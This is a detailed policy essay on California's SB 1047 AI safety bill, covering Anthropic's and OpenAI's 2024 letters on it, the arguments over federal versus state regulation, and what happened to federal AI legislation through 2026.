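Abolishing the FMD removed a potential source of bad rules, but it also ended several of the office's other tasks, including publishing anonymised reports of safety incidents, advising the Attorney General on possible violations, and charging developers fees to fund the work. The July bill had given the office twelve tasks, and only three important ones passed to GovOps. The Attorney General would have received the incident and audit reports without a specialist state office to help interpret them. Anthropic had opposed the FMD because its officials would lack experience of building frontier models, but the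 amendments left the decision to sue with lawyers who had even less of that experience.

GovOps's power over thresholds was closer to what Anthropic wanted than the text suggests. Anthropic had asked that GovOps be able only to raise the threshold, and the amended bill let it move the computing figure in either direction. But to be covered, a model also had to cost more than $100 million, and GovOps could not change that figure. Once falling prices brought the cost of 10^26 operations below $100 million, lowering the computing figure would not have brought any more models under the bill, while raising it far enough would have removed some.

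### The benefits Amodei saw

In his letter to Newsom, Amodei identified three benefits in the amended bill. He was most confident about the requirement that every developer of a covered model adopt an SSP and be honest with the public about its practices and findings, which he called "a major improvement, with very little downside". He also wrote that the details of the SSP would be up to the company, which overstates how much freedom the bill gave companies. The enrolled text lists nine things an SSP had to do, such as identify a testing procedure and explain how it dealt with later modifications to the model. A company could choose its methods, but a judge could find them inadequate. Amodei's description fits Anthropic's July proposal better than the final bill.

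Another benefit was a clearer standard of care. The bill would establish that developers may share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of their models and would tie their liability to the quality of their SSPs. Amodei thought this would push companies to write plans that worked, which is the reasoning behind the deterrence model. The effect on ordinary lawsuits would have been less direct than he implied. The four factors for judging reasonable care applied to the duties in the bill, and only the Attorney General could sue over those. A victim suing for negligence would have relied on existing law. A judge might have used the four factors in such a case but would not have had to.

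The remaining benefit Amodei named was that the bill would push companies to invest in the science of AI safety, since they might otherwise spend their money only on more capable models. Anthropic had argued in July that this science was too young for the state to prescribe methods. Amodei repeated this in August, but he added that its immaturity was also a reason to make companies invest in it. The two ideas are compatible, because a law that requires a plan but leaves the methods open rewards companies for finding better ones, which a law that fixes the methods would not do.

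He also thought large developers could probably manage the bill's burden, and that the amendments had greatly reduced Anthropic's fear that the bill would hinder innovation. But he was concerned about GovOps's influence over audits, the Attorney General's power to seek early court orders, and the requests lawmakers had refused.

### GovOps and the auditors

Amodei described the relationship between GovOps, the auditors and the developers as complex. Under the enrolled text it would have worked as follows:

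1. By January 2027, and every year afterwards, GovOps issues guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. The guidance can suggest specific contents for an SSP. A developer has to consider it but may decide not to follow it.
2. By the same date, GovOps also issues rules on how to conduct audits, and these are binding. The Board of Frontier Models has to approve both the guidance and the rules.
3. Every year from 2026, the developer hires an independent auditor. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with all its safety duties, including the duty to take reasonable care.
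4. The auditor writes a report that identifies any violations and recommends improvements. The developer does not have to adopt the recommendations.
5. The developer publishes a redacted version of the report and sends a copy to the Attorney General, who can ask to see the rest.
6. If the Attorney General concludes that the developer has broken the law, the state can ask a judge for an order, and for a fine if the violation has caused harm or poses an imminent threat.

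Anthropic worried that these steps could combine to make optional guidance compulsory. Suppose GovOps recommends a particular test of whether a model can help design a pathogen, and a developer thinks the test is poor and uses a different one. The recommendation has no legal force, but the auditor must decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and GovOps writes the rules for such assessments. If those rules told auditors to compare each developer's tests with the state's guidance, the report would record the difference, the public would read about it, and the Attorney General could cite it in court. To avoid this, the developer might run a test it considered useless. Anthropic had feared that the FMD would lead to the same outcome more directly.

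The bill contained several protections against this. The audit rules were meant to secure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of auditing, which concerns how auditors work, not which safety tests a company runs. GovOps's rules and guidance had to be consistent with those of the federal standards bodies, and a judge would have had the final say on reasonable care. Amodei's best understanding was that the arrangement would not lead to unnecessary enforcement before harm occurred. He also thought good implementation could produce well-defined standards and a well-functioning market for audits.

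He therefore objected to ambiguity, not to audits themselves. Anthropic had not asked lawmakers in July to remove the audits, and elsewhere in the August letter Amodei listed third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable. The audit provisions did contain apparent drafting errors. They required auditors to follow the GovOps regulations issued under one subdivision of the bill, but that subdivision dealt with computing thresholds, and the audit rules were in the next one. The clause on fining auditors cited the paragraph about publishing reports, when it presumably meant the following one, which prohibited auditors from misrepresenting their findings. Judges can usually work out what was meant in such cases, so the timing was a more serious problem. Audits would have started a year before the binding rules were due, and the first auditors would have had to rely on "best practices"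 for a kind of audit that hardly anyone had performed.

### Court orders before harm

An injunction can do more damage to an AI company than a fine. Blocking a release during a close race between developers may cost the company far more than 10 percent of what it spent on training. This explains why Amodei still considered injunctive relief a concern after lawmakers had restricted the fines.

He wrote that the Attorney General "retains broad authority" to enforce the whole bill through injunctions, even before harm occurs. "Retains" is slightly wrong, because the July text had allowed orders against a model only after harm or when there was an imminent risk. The August amendments removed this condition and the explicit references to shutdown and deletion, leaving only a general power to seek "injunctive or declaratory relief".

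Calvin presented this change as a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing California law. According to Calvin, courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar would be high "but reachable when truly necessary". Under that standard alone, a judge would rarely have intervened over a weak SSP before any harm, and Amodei would have had little to fear. But California courts are easier on public authorities than on private litigants. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the state's supreme court held that when a public body seeks an injunction that a law specifically provides for, and shows that it will probably win the case, the court presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm. SB 1047 specifically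 provided for injunctions, so the Attorney General could have argued for the same presumption.

The Attorney General would still have had to show a probable violation, and an order to repair an SSP is a mild remedy. The power was most worrying where the law was unclear, since the bill required reasonable care and nobody yet knew what that meant for a frontier developer. An official could have threatened an order to win concessions from a company that wanted to avoid a delay. The power could then have become the "vector for overreach" that Amodei described, though he also called it substantially narrower than the enforcement in the July bill.

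His remaining concerns were the three refusals in the table: the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the scope of whistleblower protection. Anthropic had argued in July that the short deadline would distract people dealing with an incident. Companies do manage the same limit for reporting breaches of personal data under the European Union's data protection law. However, a stolen database is easier to recognise than a model behaving dangerously, and the bill required reports of autonomous behavior as well as thefts.

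Amodei thought the burdens from these provisions would probably be manageable "if the executive branch takes a judicious approach to implementation". Newsom could have done much to meet that condition, because GovOps is part of the governor's administration and the governor would have appointed five of the board's nine members. But California's voters elect the Attorney General separately, so Newsom could not have promised restraint in seeking injunctions, the bill's most immediate power over a developer.

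### How firm the judgment was

In July Anthropic had warned that it "may or may not" support a bill that included only some of its proposed changes. Lawmakers made some of them, and in August the company still did not say whether it supported the bill. It wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this" and that some parts of the bill still seemed concerning or ambiguous.

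The sentence means that Anthropic thought the bill was more likely to do good on balance than harm, but it doesn't specify how much more likely, or how large the good or harm might be. A bill with a 70 percent chance of a modest benefit and a 30 percent chance of a harm three times as large would probably do good, but its average effect would be harmful. Amodei gave no sign of thinking that SB 1047 was such a bill, but he did see a serious way for it to go wrong. He thought one of the worst things that could happen to this young field would be for people to associate the regulation of catastrophic risk with burdensome or illogical rules.

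A governor choosing only between signing and vetoing could reasonably read "benefits likely outweigh its costs" as advice to sign. Amodei did not explicitly advise signing, and he presented the letter as help for Newsom's decision. One reason could be that a bill can be better than nothing and still worse than the bill that might replace it a year after a veto. Amodei did not make this argument, but he offered his general principles for "future regulatory efforts" that might come "instead or in addition" to SB 1047, so the letter would have been useful to Newsom whether he signed or vetoed the bill.

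Some press reports made the judgment sound firmer. On 28 August a Bloomberg story in Fortune (2024) counted Anthropic among the major names in AI that had backed the bill, and wrote that it had "cautiously supported" it. Nidumolu's Reuters report, *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*, was more exact. It kept to Anthropic's own words, quoted the company's uncertainty and did not call it a supporter, but it wrongly suggested that the revised bill had no government oversight committee. Lawmakers had abolished the FMD but kept the Board of Frontier Models and enlarged it from five members to nine.

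The Assembly passed the bill a week after Anthropic's August letter. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, the press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, named the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters and quoted several advocacy groups. It did not mention Anthropic, although a frontier developer's endorsement would have been especially useful to Wiener.

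Anthropic's later conduct also suggests that it distinguished between assessing a bill favourably and supporting it. In September 2025 it announced its support for SB 53, Wiener's next AI safety bill, and KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that it was the first large AI company to endorse the bill. Anthropic had also stated its position on SB 1047 outright in July 2024. Its silence in August 2024 on whether it supported SB 1047 was therefore probably deliberate.

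### Who thought the amendments went too far, or not far enough

Wiener presented the amendments as a success. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) reported that, in a statement on 15 August, he acknowledged they did not include every change Anthropic had requested. But he called the proposals he had accepted "very reasonable" and said he believed he had "addressed the core concerns" of Anthropic and many others in the industry. Amodei's letter, six days later, was less favorable. Two of the three concerns it listed were about enforcement before harm, which had been one of Anthropic's core concerns in July.

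Some critics thought Wiener had given away too much. TechCrunch's headline, as reproduced by Slashdot, was "California Weakens Bill To Prevent AI Disasters Before Final Vote", and its article noted that the state now had less power to hold AI companies to account. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog complained that Anthropic's suggestions had loosened legal liability, but accepted that the bill's basic framework was intact. Silicon Republic wrongly reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices until a catastrophe had happened.

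The criticism is right about fines and the loss of the FMD's staff, but it is wrong about several of Anthropic's other successes, because price lists, perjury and the catch-22 over outside testing had little to do with preventing catastrophes. Some of the amendments also made the bill stronger. The July text would have let the public see only the FMD's summaries of developers' certification reports, while the August text would have let it read redacted versions of each company's SSP and audit report. Anthropic's request for narrower whistleblower protection would probably have damaged safety the most, but lawmakers refused it.

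Opponents of the bill had the reverse complaint. Russell Wald, deputy director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance". In Wald's view, they made the bill look less controversial by appeasing "a couple of leading AI companies" but did little for academics and open-source developers. On this account, Anthropic's part in the negotiations gave the bill a respectability it had not earned. This criticism is partly right, because a favourable letter from a developer that the bill would regulate makes it harder to argue that no developer could live with the bill. But open-source developers did gain from the changes. The $10 million floor, which Anthropic had asked for, meant that most people who adapted someone else's model would have had no duties under the bill.

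Anthropic had predicted in July that its changes would broaden support, because it blamed much of the opposition on provisions that had little to do with safety. Lawmakers removed several of those provisions, including the Frontier Model Division, uniform pricing and the perjury clause, but most prominent opponents did not change their position. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom on the day of the amendments to urge a veto, and OpenAI declared its opposition the following week. Meta's state policy manager had already called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix". Elon Musk came out in favour on 27 August, calling it a "tough call", but Fortune's report does not connect his decision with the amendments. Either the provisions Anthropic blamed were not the main cause of the opposition, or lawmakers removed them too late to change most opponents' minds.

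Amodei preferred the second explanation. He told Newsom that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents had underrated the need for "clean" regulation "until very late in the process". This was also the closest his letter came to answering critics who accused Anthropic of weakening the bill. If unnecessary burdens turn people against safety regulation in general, removing them protects the cause those critics care about. The argument works well for uniform pricing but not for the whistleblower rules, which Amodei still wanted to narrow. An employee's warning may be the only way for the state to learn that a plan is inadequate even though everyone is following it.

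## OpenAI's case for federal action

On the day Amodei sent Newsom his list of pros and cons, OpenAI's Jason Kwon sent Wiener a letter that barely discussed the bill's requirements. Kwon mainly objected that regulating frontier models was a job for the federal government, an objection that would apply to almost any state bill on the subject, however well written.

### Six claims

In the letter, OpenAI made six claims that a reader can judge separately:

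- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks are national security matters, which the federal government manages best.
- Federal agencies have the expertise and resources to handle a crisis and its international side. Kwon named the White House science office, the Commerce Department, the National Security Council, and the defence and intelligence agencies.
- Experts are scarce, and states that compete for them would dilute the expertise of every agency.
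- A single set of federal rules would foster innovation better than "a patchwork of state laws" and help the United States lead on global standards.
- Federal work was already under way, through an executive order, voluntary commitments by companies and several bills in Congress.
- States should keep to narrower matters, such as bias in hiring, deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), and the building of data centres and power plants.

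Kwon also wrote that a federal framework would help the country compete with China, and that decisions about open models involve export controls and investment rules, which states do not set. His warning that engineers would leave California is about the bill's drawbacks more than who should regulate.

Most of these claims are about which government is better suited to the task. The claim that federal work was under way is different because later events could prove it wrong. If the White House and Congress did not follow through, California would have deferred to federal action that never happened.

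### National security and scarce experts

Kwon's national security claim is most persuasive where secret information matters. Judging whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon can require classified US information, which state officials and private auditors usually could not see. Intelligence agencies also know more than California does about who is trying to obtain such weapons.

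This is a good reason for federal involvement, but a weaker reason to keep states out. Under agreements with the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, most states, including California, license and inspect many users of radioactive material, such as hospitals. California has also had its own criminal law against possessing weapons of mass destruction since 1999. Nor does federal responsibility guarantee federal action. The Department of Homeland Security's power to inspect high-risk chemical plants for security against terrorists lapsed in July 2023, and Congress had still not renewed it when OpenAI wrote its letter a year later.

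The claim also covers only part of the bill, since CBRN weapons were one of its four kinds of critical harm. A cyberattack on the power grid has national security implications too, although Kwon did not use that example. But a model that commits serious crimes with little human oversight looks more like a matter for criminal law and product safety, where states have long done much of the work.

OpenAI's concern about scarce talent applied more to the July version of the bill than to the version its letter addressed, which no longer included the Frontier Model Division and its specialist staff. The yearly audits, which Kwon did not mention, would probably have drawn more experts away from federal service than state hiring. Still, the federal pool was small enough for a few departures to matter. Congress had set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department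 office that was supposed to lead on testing frontier models.

### The patchwork

A company that operates nationwide may have to comply with fifty sets of rules, which costs money and is impossible if two of them conflict. Gary Marcus, who later supported SB 1047, warned at a Senate hearing in May 2023 that different rules in Missouri and California might force companies to train expensive models more than once, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

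SB 1047 would not have created a patchwork of state rules by itself. In August 2024 no other state had a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, so California's would have been the only one. The bill's main duties concerned plans, tests, security and reports, and a developer can write one safety plan that satisfies the strictest state and use it everywhere. The patchwork came later, and by September 2026 California, New York and Illinois all had frontier safety laws, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

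Kwon compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government primarily regulates. Both comparisons help OpenAI less than they seem to, because states regulate telephones too, and the internet is a good precedent for federal leadership only while the federal government is willing to regulate it. State commissions have regulated local telephone service for more than a century. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission decided to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. California passed its own net neutrality law, written by Wiener, the next year. A federal appeals court let the law stand in 2022, reasoning that an agency that had given up its power to regulate could not also stop states from doing so.

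### What the letter left alone

Wiener replied the same day. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, he complained that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill" and had argued only that Congress should deal with the issue.

Wiener's point is nearly right. Kwon named three features of the bill as having national security implications: the SSPs, the Attorney General's enforcement powers and the Board of Frontier Models. He objected to state agencies overseeing SSPs, but not to anything an SSP had to contain, and he praised the bill's focus on the safe development of frontier systems. But he clearly opposed the bill's provision giving the Attorney General and a new board these roles.

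Kwon did not mention the duty to be able to shut a model down, the audits or the standard of reasonable care. Nor did he mention whistleblowers, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents or the customer checks, all of which Anthropic had disputed. OpenAI may have found these provisions acceptable because it already had its own safety plan. It may also have kept quiet for tactical reasons, since listing objections invites a compromise like the one Wiener had just offered Anthropic.

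The letter was hard for a lawmaker to use because Kwon did not propose any binding duty for frontier developers. If OpenAI objected only to state regulation, it should have been willing to support much the same bill in Congress, but Kwon did not offer to.

### Wiener's answers

Wiener agreed that "ideally Congress would handle this", but pointed out that it had not done so and said he was sceptical that it would.

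Ten days earlier, he had made the argument at more length to a member of Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had written to him on 7 August to oppose the bill, and Kwon quoted her letter. Lofgren wrote that she rarely gave the California legislature her views on state bills, but felt obliged to this time because her committee had jurisdiction over AI and had written one of the first federal AI laws (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

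In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told her that apart from banning TikTok, Congress had not passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". He exaggerated, since Congress had approved tens of billions of dollars for semiconductor manufacturing in 2022. But he was right about the kind of law at issue, because Congress had passed no general law on data privacy or net neutrality, and California had legislated on both.

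California was already working on two of the subjects Kwon recommended for states, and SB 1047 did not prevent that work. According to Wiener's letter to Lofgren, the state's lawmakers had begun the session with more than 50 bills on AI, and about 30 were still under consideration. Several dealt with deepfakes in elections or pornography, and one dealt with discrimination by automated decision tools. Wiener added that a number of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of these other bills, though he did not name the companies.

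State Senator Scott Wiener called the prediction that companies would leave California a "tired argument", according to Fortune (2024). He replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters.

This weakens the threat of departure, but it also gives OpenAI's side a better argument than the ones Kwon used. Hardly any frontier developer would have given up California's customers, so the state would in practice have been making a rule for the whole country, without voters elsewhere having a say. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar result in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms affected were in other states. But SB 1047 would have gone further than a condition on sales. Its duties applied before training began, even to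 a model that the company never offered in California, and a court might have rejected it for that reason.

### The former employees' letter

Two former OpenAI employees answered the company on 22 August in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), which they sent to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. William Saunders had worked on OpenAI's technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo on its policy staff. Both had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop its systems safely.

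They called the federal efforts that OpenAI had cited "woefully inadequate". They wrote that those efforts did not protect whistleblowers and did nothing to prevent a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. This description was accurate, since the executive order required companies to report information, and the bills OpenAI had endorsed supported research, education and voluntary standards.

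They also argued that California had no reason to wait, because Congress could override the state's law if it ever passed one of its own. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal statute displaces, or preempts, any state law that conflicts with it or that Congress chooses to displace. Signing SB 1047 would therefore not have legally blocked anything OpenAI wanted from Washington. It could still have made preemption politically harder, since a state with a working law will fight to keep it, as later attempts at preemption showed.

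The rest of their letter was about trust. They alleged that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between giving up the right to criticise it and losing valuable equity, and that GPT-4 had gone into use in India in violation of the company's own safety procedures. These allegations come from people in open conflict with their former employer, but they are relevant to Kwon's argument because federal policy in August 2024 depended heavily on companies keeping voluntary promises.

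Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested, but they preferred its engagement with the bill to OpenAI's opposition.

### Altman's testimony in 2023

Saunders and Kokotajlo also accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of calling for regulation and then opposing it once it was "on the table". They were thinking mainly of his appearance before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, when he asked for much stricter regulation than SB 1047.

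In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) called regulation of AI "essential" and suggested that the US government consider licensing or registration for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. Companies would test these models internally and externally before release and publish the results. Altman also proposed a US or global agency to take on the work, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023).

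He was just as definite when senators questioned him. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a licence, and Altman replied, "We've been calling for this." He said he would be "enthusiastic" about a specialised agency and agreed that it should be able to take a licence away. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them.

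Under a licensing system, a developer must get an official's approval before proceeding. SB 1047 required no licence, and the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge to stop a release. Wiener made this comparison in his letter to Lofgren and described his bill as less invasive than the approach Altman had recommended.

The charge of hypocrisy is only partly fair. Altman had asked for American and international rules, never for separate state licences, and a company can consistently want strict federal rules and no state ones. OpenAI still preferred federal regulation in August 2024, but Kwon asked for much less than Altman had in his May 2023 testimony. Kwon did not repeat the proposal for licences or a new agency, and none of the bills he listed would have required a developer to test a model before releasing it.

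Altman later moved further in the same direction. Fortune (2025) reported that he told senators in May 2025 that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and called his testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier.

### Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic accepted the core of OpenAI's argument on the same day. Amodei wrote to Newsom that these risks relate to national security and in theory "might be best handled at the federal level", but he was concerned that Congress would not act "in the necessary window of time". He estimated that serious misuse could begin between August 2025 and August 2027.

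The two companies therefore disagreed mainly about how likely Congress was to act soon, and about what to do if that was uncertain. If it was likely, a state law would add burdens for little benefit, but if not, waiting would leave only voluntary plans to address the most serious risks.

Amodei also answered the claim about expertise. He expected the US AI Safety Institute to draw on its work with Anthropic and other companies to develop non-binding guidance on national security risks, which California could use in its own regulations. Federal scientists would work out what to test for, and the state would enforce the duty to test without needing to hire many specialists. The plan's weakness was that it depended on a federal institute that an incoming administration could redirect.

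### What became of the federal efforts

President Biden's October 2023 executive order was the only item on Kwon's list that imposed duties on developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as in SB 1047, and report how it protected the model's weights and what its safety tests had found. The order did not let officials stop a model's release.

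Kwon wrote that OpenAI had "signed on" to the executive order and that it included voluntary commitments. But companies had made those commitments in July 2023, three months before the order, and nobody outside the government signs an executive order. The difference matters because a president can revoke an order alone. Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and five months after OpenAI had cited it as a reason for California to hold back.

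The US AI Safety Institute lasted longer. A week after the letters, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI kept the voluntary testing, including tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, so some of the expertise Kwon described survived. Neither body gained the power to require a test or act on a bad result.

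| Federal effort OpenAI cited | What it asked of frontier developers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Testing before release, with no penalty for failing to do it | Congress never made them binding |
| Executive order, October 2023 | Reports on large training runs, security and test results | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Voluntary access for government testers | It became CAISI in June 2025 |
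| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Nothing binding; it would have given the institute a basis in law | A Senate committee approved it, but it lapsed in January 2025 without a floor vote |
| CREATE AI Act | Nothing; it would have given researchers access to computing power and data | It lapsed in January 2025, and House members introduced it again that year |
| National Science Foundation AI Education Act | Nothing; it would have funded training in AI skills | It lapsed in January 2025 |

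Even if Congress had passed all three bills, a developer could have released a dangerous model without breaking any of them, so Kwon's description of them as bills "to regulate frontier AI models" does not fit their contents. S. 4178 came closest to regulating such models, because an institute with a secure legal basis might later have supplied the standards for binding rules.

### Washington turns to the state laws

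The main federal initiative on AI in 2025 was an attempt to stop states from regulating it. House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to that summer's budget bill, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Trump tried another route in December 2025, with an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws, and called for a federal law to preempt state rules. The order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which covers hiring and other decisions. OpenAI had named bias in hiring as a proper subject for states, so on this point the administration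 wanted to leave less to them than Kwon did.

An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can do that. The privacy group EPIC has relied on this principle to contest each of the administration's attempts at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Wiener called the combination of federal inaction and a ban on state action "absurd" in Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026).

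By the time of his complaint, federal efforts had moved far from what OpenAI requested in its letter. Kwon had asked for federal rules in place of state ones, but the 2025 ban and the December order would have removed the state rules first and left the federal ones for later.

### The proposals of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft House bill that was closer to Kwon's proposal because it paired federal duties with preemption. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that the bill would write existing federal programs into law and override state AI laws for three years. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the override would apply to state laws on AI development, a category that includes frontier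 safety laws.

The draft federal bill ran to 269 pages and would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). SB 1047 would have required them once a year. On audits, the federal government, which OpenAI preferred as the regulator, was therefore considering a stricter requirement than the state bill OpenAI had opposed.

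House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Many of these critics opposed preemption because they did not want to trade state protections for weaker federal ones. This partly supports the idea that state laws make a single federal standard harder to pass. But state laws also gave companies and their allies in Congress a reason to seek a federal bill, and in exchange for preemption, the June 2026 draft included duties that no federal bill on Kwon's list had contained.

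Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger measure by September. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, led the talks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised the terms that Reuters had reported from unnamed aides and others close to the talks:

- Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
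- The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- The law would override state AI laws.

The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This duty resembled SB 1047's reasonable care requirement, but the power to block a release went well beyond the bill, because the company, not the government, would have had to go to court. This power is closer to the licensing Altman had favoured in 2023.

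On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. A main issue was who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

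Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, senators outside the talks who had led the 2023 hearing at which Altman testified, also pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). But the president still opposed regulation, and agreement remained hard to reach, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, and that it was unclear whether the negotiators could introduce anything before the November election.

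Democrats then released their own plans in October. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks. The same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The House draft is closer to the liability approach Anthropic proposed in July 2024 than to anything in OpenAI's letter.

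By 6 December 2026 Congress had passed no law requiring frontier developers to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI was by then asking Congress for mandatory national rules while supporting four California bills, as the Washington Examiner reported in *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Anthropic's forecast has held for about two-thirds of the period it covers. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, as S. 4178 did two years earlier.

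## Catastrophic risk in the letters

In the 2024 letters to California lawmakers, Anthropic said much more than OpenAI about how soon frontier models might contribute to a catastrophe. Neither company argued that such models never could, a claim that would have made it much less important which government regulates them.

### What each company conceded

In its July letter, Anthropic named two kinds of catastrophic risk: large-scale misuse, such as cyberattacks or the production of biological weapons, and AI systems acting destructively on their own. The company wrote that current systems were "in most cases not yet capable of such harm", but saw "a strong likelihood" that they would be in the near future. It also thought private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks.

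Anthropic's August letter gave a time frame for the risks. Amodei wrote that the company's work with experts showed a trend towards "the potential for serious misuses", perhaps "in as little as 1-3 years". He named cyber and biology as examples but no longer mentioned systems that act destructively on their own.

This forecast is more cautious than it sounds. "Potential" for misuse means that a model could seriously help an attacker, which may be true even if no attacker ever uses it. "As little as" describes the early end of what Amodei thought possible. The forecast would look wrong if models still could not help attackers much in August 2027, but not merely because no catastrophe had happened by then.

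OpenAI conceded less than Anthropic. Kwon mentioned CBRN harms as examples of what the bill addressed, and wrote that federal agencies had the resources to manage "crises related to AI risks". OpenAI wanted the National Security Council to prepare for such crises, which suggests it considered them possible. But Kwon did not say whether OpenAI's own models were close to being dangerous, although the company had a framework for measuring this.

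| | Anthropic, July | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named | Large-scale misuse; destructive autonomous action | Serious misuse, with cyber and biology as examples | "Critical harms" such as CBRN |
| Could 2024 models cause them? | Mostly not yet | Not stated | Not stated |
| Timing | "The near future" | Perhaps one to three years | Not stated |
| Evidence | Amodei's Senate testimony of 2023 | Unpublished work with experts | None |
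| Would companies manage the risk without a law? | No | Probably not well | Not stated, though Kwon praised voluntary commitments |

### The evidence lawmakers received

Anthropic's July letter supported its forecast with a link to testimony its chief executive had given to a Senate subcommittee a year earlier. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by how soon he expected them. He considered bias and misinformation to be present already. Within two to three years, he thought, people might be able to misuse AI to cause large-scale destruction, above all through biology. He classed the loss of control over highly autonomous systems as a long-term risk, "at least potentially real" but abstract and distant.

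The testimony therefore supports only part of what Anthropic cited it for. In the July letter, Anthropic grouped misuse with destructive autonomous action and predicted that models would become capable of "such harm" in the near future. Amodei had told senators to expect only misuse that soon. In his August letter he forecast misuse alone, which was closer to his 2023 testimony. The August forecast also matches the testimony fairly well on timing, since he gave two to three years in July 2023, or until July 2026, and one to three years in August 2024, or until August 2027.

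Amodei's main evidence was a six-month biology study that Anthropic carried out with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialised knowledge that a person can't find on Google or in a textbook, and the researchers tested whether AI could supply it. They found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from this and saw a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years if developers did not add safeguards.

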